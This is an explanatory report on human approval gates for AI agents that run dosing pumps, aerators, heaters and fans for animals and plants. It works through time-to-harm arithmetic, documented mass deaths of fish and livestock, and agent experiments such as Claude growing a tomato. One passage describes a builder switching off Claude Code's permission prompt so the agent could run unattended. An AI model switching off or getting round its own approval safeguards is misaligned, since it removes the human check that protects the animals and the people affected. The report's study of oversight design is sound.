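# Human-in-the-Loop Approval Gates for AI Agents That Control Systems with Living Organisms

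## What is an approval gate, and why do living animals change the problem?

An approval gate is an enforced stop that holds an AI agent's proposed action until a person accepts or rejects it. Such gates are familiar to people who program with AI, where the agent suggests a command or a file edit and nothing happens until someone approves it. A newer use puts the gate in front of equipment that living animals depend on, such as dosing pumps, aerators, heaters and feeders. Nobody appears to have run a controlled test of a gate on an agent that keeps live animals. The evidence comes mostly from software agents, medical dosing machines and accidents under ordinary automation, and it applies only partly to systems with live animals.

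### A dose at ten past two

Suppose an agent monitors the sensors in a 26 °C fish tank overnight. At 2:10 a.m., while the keeper is asleep, the pH probe reads 7.0 instead of the 8.0 the keeper wants. The agent proposes running a dosing pump to add an alkaline buffer until the water is back at 8.0, and nothing in the proposal looks odd.

The pH probe does not measure ammonia, which fish excrete constantly. Ammonia takes two forms in water, one about 100 times as toxic as the other, and the share in the toxic form depends on temperature and pH. At 26 °C, that share is 0.0060 at pH 7.0 and 0.0574 at pH 8.0, according to *Ammonia in Aquatic Systems* by Francis-Floyd, Watson and colleagues. If the tank holds 1 mg/L of total ammonia, the dose raises toxic ammonia almost tenfold, from 0.006 to 0.057 mg/L. Levels above 0.05 mg/L can damage fish tissue, so this dose would probably injure the fish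 without killing them. Sensitive fish typically die at about 2 mg/L of the toxic form, which would take about 35 mg/L of total ammonia at 26 °C and pH 8.0.

Low pH and high ammonia also tend to occur together. The bacteria that clear ammonia consume alkalinity (the water's buffering capacity) and release acid, and below about 20 mg/L of alkalinity the common species no longer work effectively. The low pH reading that prompts the dose is therefore also a sign that the dose may be dangerous. Leaving the tank alone is also risky, because once the alkalinity is gone the pH can fall fast enough to kill the fish. A keeper who had tested the water that evening might reject the dose and change some of the water first, but one who had not would probably approve it.

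An *agent* is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that reads information and acts through tools over many steps. In this case, the pump is an *actuator*, which NIST, the US standards agency, briefly defines as a part "capable of changing something in the physical world". The *setpoint* is the value a controller is set to maintain, here pH 8.0. If the agent could start the pump without asking, the tank would run in *closed loop*, meaning that measurements would drive the actuator without anyone confirming each change.

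An *interlock* is a mechanism independent of the agent that blocks or stops an actuator when some condition holds. *Interlock*, a glossary entry from the industrial training company IHRDC, describes it as a control function or a mechanical or electrical connection that prevents or enables an action depending on another variable. For example, a float switch can cut off a pump when the water is too high. But an interlock that cut off the dosing pump above pH 8.3 would let the two o'clock dose through, since the pH never leaves its normal range. The relevant reading exists only on the keeper's test strip, if anywhere, which is the best argument for including the keeper in the approval process.

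*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) places approval in the *harness*, the software around a language model that runs its cycle of observing, planning and acting and carries out its tool calls. The harness enforces approval whatever the model writes. An instruction telling the agent to ask first is not a gate, because the model can fail to follow it. For a tank, this enforcement works only if the agent has no other way to control the pump.

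### Before, during or after

Human oversight can mean approving an action before it happens, watching it and stopping it if necessary, or reviewing it afterwards. These protect the animals in a tank very differently.

FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, lists ten levels of automation, from a system that offers no help to one that acts entirely alone. At one level, the system executes an action once the user approves. At the next level up, it gives the user a limited time to veto the action, and above that, it acts and then informs the user. Approval and veto are adjacent on this scale, but they differ in what happens when the user doesn't respond. If the keeper is asleep, the pump stays off under an approval gate but runs under a veto window.

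The veto window is a form of watching, which engineers also call human-on-the-loop. IEEE's *Human In The Loop* defines this as a person monitoring an autonomous system and intervening only in exceptional cases. This suits a public aquarium with a night shift, but for animals in a spare room at two in the morning, it amounts to no oversight unless an alarm wakes somebody.

Reviewing an agent's action afterwards works well for code, since a change can sit in a separate copy until a person merges it. Zhou and colleagues describe agents that act and then show the result before they commit it or continue. There is no separate copy of the water in a tank, so a keeper who reads the log in the morning can correct whatever rule produced a bad dose and prevent a second one, but only after the first has entered the tank.

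One installation can mix these forms. Zhou and colleagues treat autonomy as a setting of the harness that can be adjusted for each task and each tool. They also describe triggers that let an agent run alone until a sign of risk, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence, halts it and calls a person. The FAA chapter recommends that where uncertainty and risk are greater, automation should only suggest an action and leave the person to carry it out, which is stricter than an approval gate. That advice concerns aviation systems with trained users, and it is hard to follow in a building that is empty at night.

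### Where the agent sits

Automatic control of an animal's surroundings is much older than AI, and most of it is simple. In a fish tank, for example, a probe measures the water at 24.6 °C, and a thermostat set to 25 °C switches on the heater. The water warms, and so do the fish. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes this kind of control loop in general terms. A sensor sends a measurement to a controller, which calculates a command from the measurement and the setpoint and sends it to an actuator. In a tank or a barn, the actuator changes the environment, which in turn affects the animal. Usually no sensor measures the animal itself, so the keeper has to infer its condition.

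Control loops can also be nested, with an outer loop choosing the setpoint for an inner one. A language-model agent usually runs the outer loop. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), for example, a language model sets two product-purity targets every five minutes in a simulated chemical plant, and only the conventional control layer beneath it moves the valves.

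Speed is one reason for the arrangement. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies of language models in heating and ventilation and cites a delay of about two seconds per control step in one system for chillers. That is acceptable for decisions made every few minutes but too slow for a loop that must correct itself several times a second. Skill is another reason. When Rosenthal's agent had to move the plant to an unusual operating point, it beat a conventional model-based controller by a wide margin under the most favourable conditions. But when it had to hold the plant steady against disturbances, which is most of what life support involves, it accumulated about ten times the controller's error.

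Both works concern machinery and buildings, and 12 of the 15 control studies that Neubauer and colleagues reviewed ran only in simulation. The lesson about layers should still apply to systems that house animals, because it depends on timing and control error and very little on what the equipment serves. If an agent changes a setpoint from 25 to 26 °C and then crashes, the thermostat keeps holding 26 °C.

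Dosing often breaks this pattern. If a pump has no inner loop, the agent sets the dose itself, in millilitres, and no simpler controller can reduce the effect of a mistake. In *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026) built agents that directly chose the amounts of water and fertilizer for a simulated wheat field over a 241-day season, with no person involved.

### What animals add

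Kaushik and colleagues chose farming because it combines things that make physical decisions hard: long timeframes, irreversible actions, and results that appear only at harvest. Work with live animals involves the same difficulties. But a bad decision in the wheat trial only reduced simulated yield, and the researchers could run the season again. Four features make the problem harder when an approval gate covers live animals.

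Much of the safety of coding agents comes from being able to restore an earlier state, and Zhou and colleagues count rollback among the benefits of running an agent in an isolated workspace. A dead animal cannot be restored, and a water problem can be only partly corrected at best. Francis-Floyd and colleagues suggest changing 25% to 50% of the water to remove some of the ammonia, but this dilutes the chemical and does not repair a damaged gill. A reviewer who would approve a doubtful code change because it can be reverted cannot rely on that when an action could harm animals.

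*Harm can be delayed and hidden.* Ammonia is colourless, and at levels toxic to fish it is also odourless. Fish may fall ill weeks after somebody has corrected the water. The table in the Merck Veterinary Manual's *Common Environmental Hazards for Fish* lists no physical signs for copper poisoning, only sudden death, and states that in some acute cases of chlorine poisoning a test done afterwards may find no chlorine. This makes later review less reliable and can mislead reviewers about future approvals. A keeper who approves a harmful dose and sees the fish swimming normally the next morning may conclude that such doses are safe.

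*The environment keeps changing while a request waits.* Suppose the agent had proposed a gentler correction, to pH 7.8, where the toxic share at 26 °C is 0.0370. With 1 mg/L of total ammonia, this gives 0.037 mg/L of toxic ammonia, which is below the damage level. If total ammonia rises to 1.5 mg/L by the time the keeper wakes, the same correction gives 0.056 mg/L, which is above the damage level. Approving it would now be a mistake, even though the request on the keeper's phone looks the same. Code changes can also become outdated while they await approval, but version-control software flags many of the conflicts, and a tank has no comparable check unless somebody builds one.

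Waiting for approval can also kill animals. When a pond runs out of oxygen, all the fish die at about the same time, often at night, according to a fact sheet from the University of Florida's extension service, UF/IFAS. Waiting when in doubt is a sensible rule for a coding agent, because holding an action mainly causes delay, but the same rule can kill all the fish in a pond if the held action is starting an aerator.

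### Time to harm

How long a request may safely wait depends on the *time to harm*, which is the time between a fault or wrong action and injury to the animals if nobody intervenes. Safety engineers use a closely related concept called process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, from an association of industrial equipment users, defines it as the period between a failure and the hazardous event if the safety function does not operate. Time to harm is slightly broader because it also covers working equipment that correctly carries out a bad command.

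For a fault that somebody must correct, a gate is workable only if

time to detect the fault + time for the person to answer + time for the remedy to take effect < time to harm.

Suppose an air pump fails at 1:00, the oxygen probe raises an alarm at 1:20, the first fish will be injured at 2:30, and a spare pump needs ten minutes to restore the oxygen. The keeper then has from 1:20 to 2:20 to wake, read the request and accept it. EEMUA calls that hour the *Operator Response Time*. The term means the time available before somebody must act, and a particular person may need far longer. If the keeper's phone is on silent until seven, the fish die even though the agent proposed the right action at 1:20. According to EEMUA's note on process safety time, a safety system should respond quickly enough under worst-case conditions. Applying that standard to a gate would mean timing the keeper at night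 rather than at a desk in the afternoon.

Every gated proposal has two such times, one for carrying out a wrong action and one for withholding a right one. With the buffer, toxic ammonia rises as soon as the dose mixes into the water, but while the pH is falling, the reviewer may have hours to decide. With the air pump, waiting for approval is what kills the animals.

Approval can stop a wrong action, but it also delays every right one and takes up a person's attention. An agent that revises its setpoints every five minutes, as Rosenthal's did, makes 288 decisions a day. Approving them all at one minute each would take a person nearly five hours a day, and 96 of the requests would arrive during an eight-hour night. NIST's guide lists among its design considerations both that human oversight is essential in most safety-critical operations and that humans may be unable to meet the timing a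 process requires.

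## How do animals come to harm when dosing, pumps or air supply go wrong?

An approval gate acts only on commands, so its value depends on how the harm comes about. The keeper who gets a request at 2:10 a.m. can refuse the dose, but in most documented accidents that killed animals in tanks and barns, there would have been no bad command to refuse. Failures fall into five kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | Could a gate on commands stop it? |
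|---|---|---|
| Wrong command | The agent proposes 500 ml of buffer when 50 ml is right | Yes, if the reviewer notices |
| Sensible command, false reading | A dirty probe shows pH 7.0 in water at 8.0, so the agent proposes buffer | Only if the reviewer has other information |
| Correct command, badly executed | A pump sticks on after a ten-second dose and runs all night | No, because the command was right |
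| Needed action not taken | The air pump fails and nobody starts the spare | No, and waiting for approval can make it worse |
| Fault with no command | A blocked pipe sends contaminated water into the tanks | No, because there is nothing to approve |

People or conventional controllers, not AI agents, ran the equipment in all the accidents below. Most of the accounts come from newspapers and the trade press, which are more likely to report hundreds of deaths at once than one sick animal. The cases therefore help explain how such failures unfold, but they don't reliably show how often each kind occurs. Many accidents also involve more than one kind of failure, as when a fuse blows and then nobody starts the spare fan.

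### Wrong commands and false information

An approval gate is best suited to stopping plainly wrong commands, such as a dose ten times too large, but none of the accidents described here began with one. Such mistakes may be rare when a person who knows the tank measures the dose, or keepers who make them may not tell reporters. Either way, these accidents are a poor guide to how often an agent would propose such a dose, since an agent cannot look at the bottle and may make hundreds of decisions a day.

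Harm from a sensible command based on false information is better documented. In April 2015, staff at the Texas State Aquarium in Corpus Christi wanted to treat their fish for parasites with trichlorfon, a common drug. They first tried it in a small tank, which *Mislabelled chemical led to fish kill at US aquarium* (Practical Fishkeeping) describes as standard procedure, and the fish were unharmed. Staff then got approval to treat the aquarium's two largest exhibits, but they took the powder from a different container with the same label. The next day, about 400 fish were dead, including a tiger shark, according to *Toxic chemical kills hundreds of fish at Texas aquarium*. The Associated Press (2015) put the count at 389 and reported that, according to preliminary laboratory results, the powder was a poisonous chemical used in film processing and as a stabilizer in paint and motor fuels.

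The aquarium already had something close to an approval gate, because staff dosed the large exhibits only after a successful test. If an agent had proposed the treatment, it would have named the right drug and cited the test, and a careful reviewer would probably have approved it. Changing the procedure would have helped more than reviewing the proposal more carefully. Testing powder from the second container would have killed only the fish in the small tank. If staff had treated one large exhibit and waited overnight, the fish in the other would probably have survived.

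Three years later, the aquarium's chief executive said it was sending every bulk chemical it received to a laboratory for testing (KRIS TV, *Texas State Aquarium ensuring safety of animals*, 2018). Staff also monitored the animals' breathing rates during treatments. Laboratory testing can catch a mislabelled powder before it reaches the water, whereas a change in breathing shows only that something is already wrong.

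An agent's false information would usually come from a sensor. If a dirty probe misreads the water, the keeper's phone shows the same wrong number that the agent acted on. The keeper can expose the error with a test strip or a second probe, but not by rechecking the phone.

### Pumps that don't stop

Many of the reports of dosing pumps that ran too long come from forums for coral reef hobbyists, who often use automatic pumps. These reports are anecdotes, and the owners usually diagnosed the cause themselves.

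One aquarium owner, who posts as editour2, normally dosed 25 ml of trace elements a week. One Friday the pump emptied the whole container, about 1,775 ml or 71 weeks' supply, into the tank in roughly three hours. Four fish died, but the other fish and the corals survived. About two weeks earlier, the owner had noticed that this channel was not dosing at all and later cleaned a clogged valve, but had not recalibrated the pump.

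In another thread, *Alk & Ca overdose*, an owner described a pump whose four heads all stuck on overnight. It put three to four gallons (11 to 15 litres) each of an alkaline solution and a calcium solution into a 400-gallon tank, and one fish died. The owner had set a dosing program on only two of the heads, so the other two ran without any command.

If an agent had asked permission to dose the weekly 25 ml, the keeper would rightly have approved it. The error arose between the command and the water, after the point where an approval gate can act. The amount in the container limited the damage, and editour2 resolved never again to leave more than two weeks' worth in it. With 50 ml in the container, the same fault would have delivered two doses instead of 71.

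Heaters can fail in the same way. In 2008, a heating and cooling system apparently malfunctioned in the stingray exhibit at Brookfield Zoo, near Chicago. The water was supposed to stay at about 79 °F (26 °C) but reached 89 °F (32 °C), killing 16 rays (Omar, *Brookfield Zoo Stingrays Die After Malfunction*). A later report put the number at 19. If the setpoint was correct throughout, an approval gate on setpoint changes would not have prevented the deaths, because there was no change to review.

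### A blocked pipe in California

At about 8 a.m. on 9 August 2022, a student employee at a fish research centre of the University of California, Davis, found the fish dead in their tanks. About 21,000 had died overnight and about 100 survived, according to Do-Khanh's *Report released about death of 21,000 fish at UC Davis research center*. Workers examined the pump and the water every day, and somebody had inspected the fish the evening before, according to The Log's *21,000 Fish Die in 'Catastrophic Failure' at California Research Center*. Almost all the fish died within 12 hours.

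The cause was chlorine, which the centre added to its outgoing wastewater as a disinfectant. Anthony Farrell, a zoologist at the University of British Columbia, investigated at the university's invitation and worked out how it had reached the fish:

1. Over several decades, minerals built up inside a sealed pipe that carried wastewater away.
2. The deposits blocked the pipe, and chlorinated water backed up behind them.
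3. The chlorine entered a second line, which supplied water to lubricate the pumps at the centre's well.
4. The well supplied the fish tanks, so the chlorine flowed into them.

Farrell found that there was no forewarning and that no individual or group was to blame, according to UC Davis' *Report on Mass Fish Death Released*.

Even a gate on every command in the building would not have helped. If an agent had controlled the chlorination, it would have proposed adding the usual amount of chlorine to the wastewater that night, and the reviewer would have approved it as on every night before. Nothing in the request concerned the fish tanks. A chlorine sensor on the incoming water could have closed a valve in time, but a false reading could also cut off the supply. Farrell recommended replacing the disinfection system and refitting the water lines, which addresses the route the chlorine took.

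Small faults can have similar effects in a barn. On a Dutch pig farm in Heeswijk-Dinther, water from a tiny hole in a hose sprayed onto a cable duct near the ceiling, ran along it into the fuse box and caused a short circuit. An alarm went off, and the farmer set up portable fans and called a vet, but too late to save about 70 pigs, according to Pig Business' *Noodventilatoren mochten niet baten bij uitval ventilatie*.

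A fault can also affect something that no instrument measures. Zoo Knoxville in Tennessee lost more than 30 reptiles in a building with an automatic temperature alarm. City of Knoxville's *Zoo Knoxville Suffers Loss of 32 Reptiles* reports that the alarm system passed its tests and had sent no alert that night. City of Knoxville's *Cause of Zoo Knoxville Reptile Deaths* reports that later examinations of the bodies pointed to a toxic substance as the most likely cause but did not identify it. An AI agent connected to the same thermometers would have had no reason to propose any action.

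### Barns without air

Pigs and chickens in closed barns depend on fans for fresh air and cooling. When the fans stop, restarting them or getting air in some other way is usually the obvious response. In the documented disasters, that response came too late or not at all, and the point of failure between the alarm and the remedy varied.

About 180,000 chickens died on a farm near Helensville, New Zealand, in November 2019 after the power and then the backup generator failed and no alarm went off, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Nearly 200k chickens die after 'suffocating' during power cut*. The alarm depended on an internet router that had no backup power, according to *Mass Chicken Death Investigation Reveals Gaping Flaws In Aotearoa's Animal Welfare System*, a campaign group's statement on Scoop that cites the New Zealand Herald.

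Animals have died in equipment failures where alerts did not reach staff. On an Australian pig farm, a security company was alerted that the cooling system had failed but could not reach the employees on call, according to The Daily Advertiser's *Baked to death*. Staff discovered the deaths the next morning. In Manitoba, Canada, about 2,000 pigs died during a storm in April 2022 after backup generators and the phone notification system both failed. Even if the alert had worked, employees could not have reached the barn easily because the storm had closed highways, CBC's *Thousands of pigs die after April storm knocked out power* reports. The Helensville farm had also lost both main and backup power less than three years before the Manitoba storm, although an industry representative called such a double loss incredibly rare in Manitoba Co-operator's *"Perfect storm" power outage results in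 2,000 pig deaths*.

In Winterswijk, the Netherlands, 900 pigs suffocated when the ventilation failed. The Dutch food safety authority (NVWA) found that the ventilation alarm had worked badly and that the farmer had not responded adequately to the alerts that did arrive, according to Pig Business' *Varkens Winterswijk gestikt door uitvallen ventilatie*.

In 2018, about 1,200 pigs died in Haaren, also in the Netherlands. The agriculture minister relayed the farmer's account in written answers to parliament, published as Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Ouwehand (PvdD) aan de Minister van Landbouw* (2018). According to the farmer, an alarm went off at night, and he went to the barn but could not find the cause. He made a round of the barn the next morning. A few hours later the alarm went off again, and he found that the ventilation had stopped and the pigs were dead. Inspectors found no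 defects in the alarm or the emergency system.

*Animals can die before a person responds to an alarm.* During a heatwave in July 2019, a power cut stopped the air supply to a barn in Maarheeze that housed about 2,100 pigs. The farmer told a local newspaper that he went to the barn as soon as his phone alarm went off and found many of the pigs already dead, according to DutchNews (2019). In the same heatwave, about 900 of 1,140 pigs died in a barn in Middelharnis, where the alarm went off at 2:30 a.m. That farmer had tested the alarm 11 days earlier and managed to restart the ventilation by hand, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Ouwehand (PvdD) aan de Ministers van Landbouw* (2019). Nobody knows exactly when the fans stopped, so the alarm may have been late.

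An approval request would go through the same router to the same phone and have to wake the same farmer, and the power cut that stopped the fans could also stop the request. An agent at Middelharnis that could restart the fans, but only with permission, would have helped the pigs little or not at all. That is a strong reason to treat urgent rescue actions differently from doses.

Automatic rescue systems can fail too. In a French case recorded in ARIA, the government's accident database, a thunderstorm cut the power to a pig house, the automatic opening that should have let in air malfunctioned, and 234 pigs suffocated. A late human response can still help. At another Dutch farm, the fire brigade brought in fans and estimated that about two-thirds of 800 pigs had already died. Most of those pigs were only unconscious, and Agraaf's *Varkens bewusteloos na uitvallen ventilatie, 39 dieren overleden*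 gives the final toll as 39.

People can also fail to act because they have lost the information that would have alerted them. In November 2023, criminals encrypted the data on a computer connected to the milking system of Swiss farmer Vital Bircher and demanded about $10,000, which he did not pay. According to press reports in 2024, including heise online's *Switzerland*, a calf then died in the womb and Bircher noticed too late to save the cow.

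NC State Extension's *Milk Cow dies in Data Hostage Case* reports that Bircher lost recent records for a herd of more than 70 cows, including insemination dates, though parts of the milking system could keep working without the computer. Some retellings wrongly said that hackers had taken control of the milking robot. Nobody sent a harmful command, so an approval gate would have had nothing to stop. A reviewer who lost the same records would also be less able to judge an agent's proposals.

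### A quick response at Brookfield

Animals can also die in the daytime with staff present, as happened at Brookfield Zoo's stingray exhibit on 10 July 2015. A staff member monitored the alarm system around the clock, and five people were always at the exhibit, according to Shaw Local's *Stingray Bay habitat at Brookfield Zoo closed for season* (2015). At 1:45 p.m. the alarm signalled a drop in oxygen. Staff confirmed the low level remotely, went to the tank and had the oxygen back to normal within 20 minutes of the alarm.

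Even so, 54 rays died, 50 of them cownose rays and four southern stingrays. RB Landmark's *Zoo officials probe stingray deaths* (2015) reports that most died that afternoon and several in the evening. Three days later, Bill Zeigler, the zoo's senior vice president for animal programs, said that staff had "absolutely no idea" what had happened. They were starting to test every component and looking into a biological cause. No public explanation seems to have followed.

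The case is hard to classify because the original fault may have involved no command, and low oxygen may not have been the only problem. But Zeigler also said that the rays had begun to behave strangely at about the time the alarm went off. If low oxygen was the cause, the harm had probably begun before anyone could have answered a request. An agent that opened an oxygen valve at 1:45 without asking might have saved some of the rays, or none, and waiting for approval could only have reduced the chance of saving any.

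Stingray exhibits remain vulnerable. The zoo in Omaha, Nebraska, closed its exhibit in summer 2025 after several rays died. The exhibit has since reopened with improved life support, biological filters and water-chemistry monitoring, according to The Reader (2026).

### Twenty minutes of oxygen

A simple calculation shows how little time a densely stocked tank allows. Suppose it holds 50 kg of fish per cubic metre, and each kilogram of fish uses 300 mg of oxygen an hour. The second figure is a round assumption, since consumption varies with species, size, temperature and feeding. A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so if the oxygen supply stops:

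50 kg/m³ × 300 mg per kg per hour = 15,000 mg/m³ per hour = 15 mg/L per hour

If the water starts at 9 mg/L, it reaches 4 mg/L after (9 − 4) ÷ 15 = 1/3 of an hour, or 20 minutes, and 2 mg/L after 28 minutes. Most fish do well at 5 mg/L, become uncomfortable at 4 and suffocate at 2, according to US Fish and Wildlife Service figures in UC Davis' *Water tests confirm low oxygen in arboretum where fish died*. The calculation ignores the oxygen that enters through the surface, which would slow the fall, and the oxygen that bacteria use, which would speed it up.

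The keeper who must approve the request gets only part of the 20 minutes. If the alarm goes off at 6 mg/L, 12 minutes have passed and 8 remain before the water reaches 4 mg/L. If a spare aerator needs three minutes to take effect, the keeper has five minutes to wake up, read the request and approve it. At Brookfield, oxygen was back to normal 20 minutes after the alarm, which is four minutes after this tank would have reached 2 mg/L. Setting the alarm at 8 mg/L would double the time left before 4 mg/L to 16 minutes, but it would probably also wake the keeper for harmless dips.

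The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The fall to 4 mg/L takes 10 minutes if the fish use twice as much oxygen, 40 minutes if they use half as much, and 3 hours and 20 minutes if the tank holds a tenth as many fish. Time to harm therefore varies between tanks and from day to day, and a gate that was safe when the fish were small may not be safe after they have grown.

Other hazards develop far more slowly. The Merck Veterinary Manual associates low oxygen and chlorine with sudden mass deaths, but lists nitrate, a waste product that builds up in tanks, as a cause of death only over time. The manual's threshold for harm is 70 mg/L, measured as nitrogen. A tank at 20 mg/L that gains 1 mg/L a day would take 50 days to reach that level, compared with 20 minutes in the oxygen example. A request to change some of the water can therefore wait until morning, or until the weekend.

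Slow changes give the reviewer time but make mistakes harder to see. Suppose the right daily dose of a buffer is 50 ml and the agent proposes 55 ml. Few keepers would question the extra 5 ml, but after 30 approvals the tank has received an extra 150 ml, or three full doses. A reviewer who sees only today's amount will almost certainly miss this, but might catch it if also shown the month's total and the trend in water chemistry.

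## Which AI agents already run equipment that keeps organisms alive?

AI agents already operate lights, heaters, fans and pumps for living things, and the best-documented cases involve plants. The agents' builders usually let them act without human approval. In fish farming, researchers have built language models that advise farmers and one that can command a feeder, though they tested it only on recorded video.

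### A tomato plant in Boise

On 24 November 2025, Martin DeVido, a web developer in Boise, Idaho, planted a tomato seed in a grow tent and put Claude, Anthropic's language model, in charge of it. No human could water the plant, switch on the light or otherwise intervene, even if it was dying, according to *Sol, the tomato grown by an AI*, an unofficial account of the experiment. Claude controlled a grow light, a heat mat, two fans, a humidifier and a water pump. The experiment ended on 4 March 2026, day 100, with six to eight ripe tomatoes.

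Claude checked the plant every 15 to 30 minutes. It read the temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide and soil moisture, looked at a camera image, and decided which devices to run. When it watered, it usually gave 200 ml. *CLAUDE + SOL*, by DeVido (posting as @d33v33d0), describes the tool Claude then used to pause until the next check. Claude set the time of that check and wrote a summary of what it had seen and done, and the software deleted everything else from the cycle. Otherwise, months of sensor readings would have exceeded the amount of text the model can work from at once.

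If the summary left out a keeper's reason for rejecting a dose, the agent might submit the same dose for approval half an hour later. Every summary would also have to preserve a running total of doses, so it is safer to store the total where the agent cannot change it.

Claude ran 48 to 96 times a day, too often for a person to approve every decision. Approving only the watering would have been much easier. The plant's water use rose from about 1,200 ml to 2,200 ml a day, so a person would have had six to eleven 200 ml doses to approve each day.

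The worst failure came about a month in, when a software error in the microcontroller, the small computer that switched the devices, brought the whole system down. When Claude came back online, everything was off and the plant was wilting. Claude turned on the light, the heat mat and a fan and gave emergency water, and the leaves recovered. As with the barn fans that stopped, an approval gate could not have prevented the crash and might have delayed the rescue.

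The accounts disagree about the timing of the crash and the rescue. Anthropic's *Claude and Sol the trophy tomato* (2026), the listing for a conference talk by DeVido, dates the crash to day 30, while the unofficial account dates it to day 34. The unofficial account says Claude found the plant in the middle of the day, but MDZ's *La inteligencia artificial que cultiva tomates*, a news report in Spanish, puts the rescue at 3 a.m. The plant reportedly spent 14 hours in darkness, but that figure comes from a journal Claude wrote at the end, and Claude was offline for at least part of the outage.

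It is also unclear how the system restarted. Anthropic's listing mentions a "guardian daemon" for recovery, a background program that presumably watched the other software and restarted it after a failure. If it was already running when the microcontroller crashed, 14 hours was a slow recovery. DeVido may instead have added it afterwards, or restarted the hardware himself. The listing describes the whole run as free of human intervention, but the unofficial account counts zero interventions "in daily care", which would not rule out a repair.

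### A lab, a garden and a public farm

Another builder used Claude to monitor a room for plant tissue culture, which means growing plants from cells or small pieces of tissue in sterile containers. *The Agent Goes Autonomous*, a blog post about the project, covers the first 17 hours in March 2026. The builder ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, every 15 minutes on a small computer. Claude Code normally asks permission before it runs a command, but the builder turned off this approval gate with an option called "dangerously skip permissions", presumably because nobody would be there to answer every 15 minutes.

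That was a small risk at the time because the agent could read sensors and write a log but had no heater or other actuator to control, and the room held no cultures yet. The builder reviewed all 61 cycles and judged every decision correct, including nine warnings about dry air, but also found an error that the agent had missed.

The agent had been requesting the last hour of readings but receiving everything since the computer started. Two parts of the software wrote the time in slightly different formats, so the filter for recent readings let every reading through. At one reading every 30 seconds, an hour should give about 120, but the agent got 497. It therefore reported about four hours of data as a one-hour trend, and nothing crashed or raised an alarm.

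This error could have misled a human reviewer too if a heater had been connected. If the room had cooled for three hours and then begun to warm, the agent would still have reported that it had cooled "over the past hour" and might have asked to turn on the heater. The reviewer would have seen the same mislabelled trend. The builder found the error by comparing the number of readings with the expected number, a check few people would make before approving a request on their phone.

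The builder also found that the agent, unlike the sensor server, did not restart after a power interruption, and set it to start automatically. In a barn, the same flaw would leave the animals without their agent just after a power cut. The builder concluded that the room was not ready for cultures, mainly because humidity was below the 40% minimum in 12.1% of readings. A heater was added later, with an ordinary program doing the fast switching and Claude supervising. The human role was to read the logs afterwards and rewrite the agent's instructions.

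Mistakes do less harm when an agent runs a vegetable bed. *I gave an agent a lakehouse and control of my garden* (de la Torre, 2026) describes how Claude first advised on what to plant and how deep to make the bed. De la Torre then added eleven sensors and a camera, and an agent now waters two square metres of cabbage, broccoli, lettuce and spinach. If it waters badly, the garden loses some vegetables. The bed is at de la Torre's home, where a person can notice a wilting lettuce and water it by hand.

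*An Interactive Tomato Farm Overseen By AI* (Bos, 2026) describes Gerd Nicolay's tomato farm, which has automatic lighting and watering. Four AI models decide together how to care for the plants, and visitors to the farm's public website can recommend actions to them. This reverses an approval gate, since people propose actions and the models decide. Bos mentions no failures, and a bad suggestion could do little damage beyond a few tomatoes. If a fish tank were run this way, strangers could try to persuade the models to give a harmful dose.

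Arduino Project Hub's *Clawrophyll* (2026) describes a talking houseplant, a potted cedar looked after by an AI agent. Firmware, the low-level software that runs a device, enforces fixed limits on what the agent can do, and these limits work even when nobody is awake.

A project's description of itself is a poor guide to what its agent controls. Farmer Fred, a Claude-based agent intended to grow and sell sweet corn, is described on its website as fully autonomous. But when Xu asked the agent by email, it replied that three people were the real authorities (*Can AI Grow Corn?*, 2026). By spring 2026 it had sent emails, run more than a hundred daily checks and spent $12.99 on a web domain, but people still had to do the field work. Claude had even less power over a crop of sweet potatoes (Tini, *Claude faces reality*). When the temperature passed 30 degrees, it had to persuade the grower to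 cool the beds.

### Why one healthy tomato is weak evidence

In DeVido's experiment, a language model operated six devices for months and revived a wilting plant after an outage. That is an achievement, but it is weak evidence that an agent would keep animals safe.

One problem is the sample size, since an agent that killed half the plants in its care would still keep a single plant alive half the time. If each plant independently survives with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* plants survive is *pⁿ*. A common convention is to rule out a value of *p* only if it would make the observed result less than 5% likely. One surviving plant therefore rules out only survival rates below 5%. DeVido's company, AutonCorp, now has eight growing pods in the field. Even if all eight plants survived, the true survival rate could be as low as 69%, since 0.69⁸ is about 0.05.

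The accounts also don't mention a comparison plant grown on a simple timer, so it is unclear how much Claude contributed. A reader commenting on Bos's article about the public tomato farm said they grow hydroponic tomatoes without AI. AutonCorp intends to use its pods for proper comparisons, but it has not yet published a scientific paper, according to the unofficial account.

Successes also attract more attention than failures. Semafor's *Claude grows tomatoes and crypto pays for it* reports that fans of the tomato created a cryptocurrency with a market value of about $1 million, which now funds DeVido's work. A plant that died early would probably not have attracted that support. Results were worse in a student course at Carnegie Mellon University, where teams built agents to tend plants for two weeks at a time. Faulty soil-moisture sensors affected every team, and plants went without water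 they needed.

The biggest difference between the tomato and an animal is probably how quickly a failure harms them. The tomato apparently survived 14 hours in the dark, whereas a densely stocked fish tank can run low on oxygen in 20 minutes. If the tank's air supply fails at a random moment and the agent wakes every 30 minutes, there is a one in three chance that the agent will not wake within those 20 minutes. Better judgement by the model would not fix that. The tank would need an oxygen alarm that can wake the agent, or a spare air pump that starts without it.

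Survival is also too low a standard for animals, because a fish with damaged gills would count as a success in a trial that measured only deaths. A drooping leaf, by contrast, can recover fully, and a camera can show the recovery.

### Advice and control on fish farms

A language model can be useful on a fish farm without controlling anything. AQUA, for example, answers questions for farmers, hatchery managers and researchers. Its developers collected 55,105 documents on subjects from breeding to water quality, and specialists helped write and grade the training questions (Narisetty, Kattamanchi and colleagues, 2025, *AQUA*). If AQUA recommended ten times the right dose of a treatment, a person would still have to measure it out, but a farmer who has to ask for the dose may not know enough to spot the mistake.

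In *Machine Learning in Fish Farming*, O'Donncha, Papandroulakis and colleagues (2026) also treat AI mainly as support for people, and ask how human expertise and AI-based insights can best work together. But they expect automation to reduce manual labour, and a farm that cuts staff because of AI will have fewer people to check the AI's recommendations.

A system for feeding rainbow trout, which Liang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *THPL*, presented in October, is closer to direct control. It works in four steps:

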